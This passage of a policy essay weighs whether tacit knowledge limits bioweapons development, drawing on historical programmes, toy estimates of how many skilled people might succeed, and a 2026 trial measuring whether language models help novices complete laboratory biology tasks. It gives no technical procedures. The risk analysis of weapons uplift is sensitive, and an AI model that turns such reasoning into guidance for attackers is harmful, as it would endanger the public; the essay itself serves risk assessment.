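Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that the right training and materials are not enough to make a biological weapon, because past programmes also depended on tacit knowledge. People learn this kind of skill through practice and contact with others, and find it hard to pass on in writing. In those programmes, much of it belonged to teams rather than individuals. Programmes wasted their expertise when they were badly managed or so secretive that colleagues couldn't talk to each other.

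If she is right, the skilled-pool argument is based on the wrong count. Suppose 30,000 people are able to contribute and one in 1,000 is willing, which leaves 30. They could make 30 attempts if each could act alone, but at most six if an attempt takes five people with different skills. Even six would require the right mix of skills among the 30, and they would have to find each other before the police found them, which might well not happen.

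The South African programme offers some support, although it was nuclear. When Armscor took over, it received working designs from the atomic energy agency. It finished its first model in April 1982, but didn't finish one that met its own standards until August 1987. Armscor probably spent some of that time relearning what the agency's staff already knew. But the Institute for Science and International Security attributes the delay largely to very strict safety and reliability requirements, and to secrecy that forced Armscor to make many parts itself. A group with lower standards might have been faster.

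Staff in South Africa's programme received only the information they needed for their jobs, and the rule was not to ask for more. This secrecy reduces the number of people who can leak information, but it also keeps an engineer from learning that a colleague has already solved her problem.

Leitenberg reports, however, that the Soviet programme benefited from published American books and reports, and that nearly all its later research directions could be seen in the earlier American programme. This weakens the claim that outsiders can learn little from documents, but it doesn't refute it, because the Soviet Union had thousands of scientists and many years to put what it read into practice.

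Defenders of the skilled-pool argument can also reply that the objection applies mainly to beginners. Someone with ten years in a laboratory has plenty of tacit knowledge, and Esvelt's count is meant to include only trained people. Trained people may still lack the particular skills a weapon needs, as Aum's virologist apparently did. Another reply is that the skill required falls as companies sell finished components and services. The Nautilus Institute paper notes that even state programmes buy commercial parts where they can, since this is much quicker and cheaper than making them.

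We can't tell from the historical record how large the barrier is, because there have been few programmes, their aims differed widely, and historians can study only the ones that came to light. In the formula, tacit knowledge mainly lowers the chance of success. If that chance falls from 10% to 0.1%, as in the last row of the table, the average wait rises from 33 years to 3,300. How worrying the pool of skilled people is therefore depends much more on the size of this barrier than on the number of people.

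### Whether language models help beginners

AI could weaken the objection by acting as a tutor that answers questions at the laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others.

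These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't show that language models made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or almost tripled it. The group with language models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, which suggests a benefit too small for the overall success rates to reveal.

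The trial is evidence against the strongest claims about AI in mid-2025. If most beginners could have done the work with the models available then, far more than four of the 77 would have finished.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, because its participants used systems from mid-2025 and AI has improved a lot since then. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

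The study also doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have training. AI could help an experienced biologist more than a beginner who gets stuck on basic technique, because she can judge whether a model's answer makes sense and may need help with only one unfamiliar step. It could also help her less, if she already knows most of what the model can tell her. The participants worked in a supplied laboratory and had no reason to hide, so their success rates aren't estimates of how often a real attacker would succeed.

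Small improvements in beginners' chances could matter because there are so many beginners. Suppose 30,000 trained people each have a 10% chance of success, and 30 million educated beginners each have a one in 100,000 chance. If everyone tried, 3,000 trained people and 300 beginners would succeed. If an AI system made beginners ten times as likely to succeed, 3,000 of them would succeed too, although each would still have only a one in 10,000 chance. No trial of a few hundred people could detect a change between such low odds, so researchers have to test easier tasks and guess how the results apply to harder ones.

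Even for the tasks Hong and colleagues used, the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, it would have needed about 640 novices, four times as many as took part. A trial of trained people could be smaller. If half of them could finish the work without AI, about 110 participants would give the same chance of detecting a rise to 75%.
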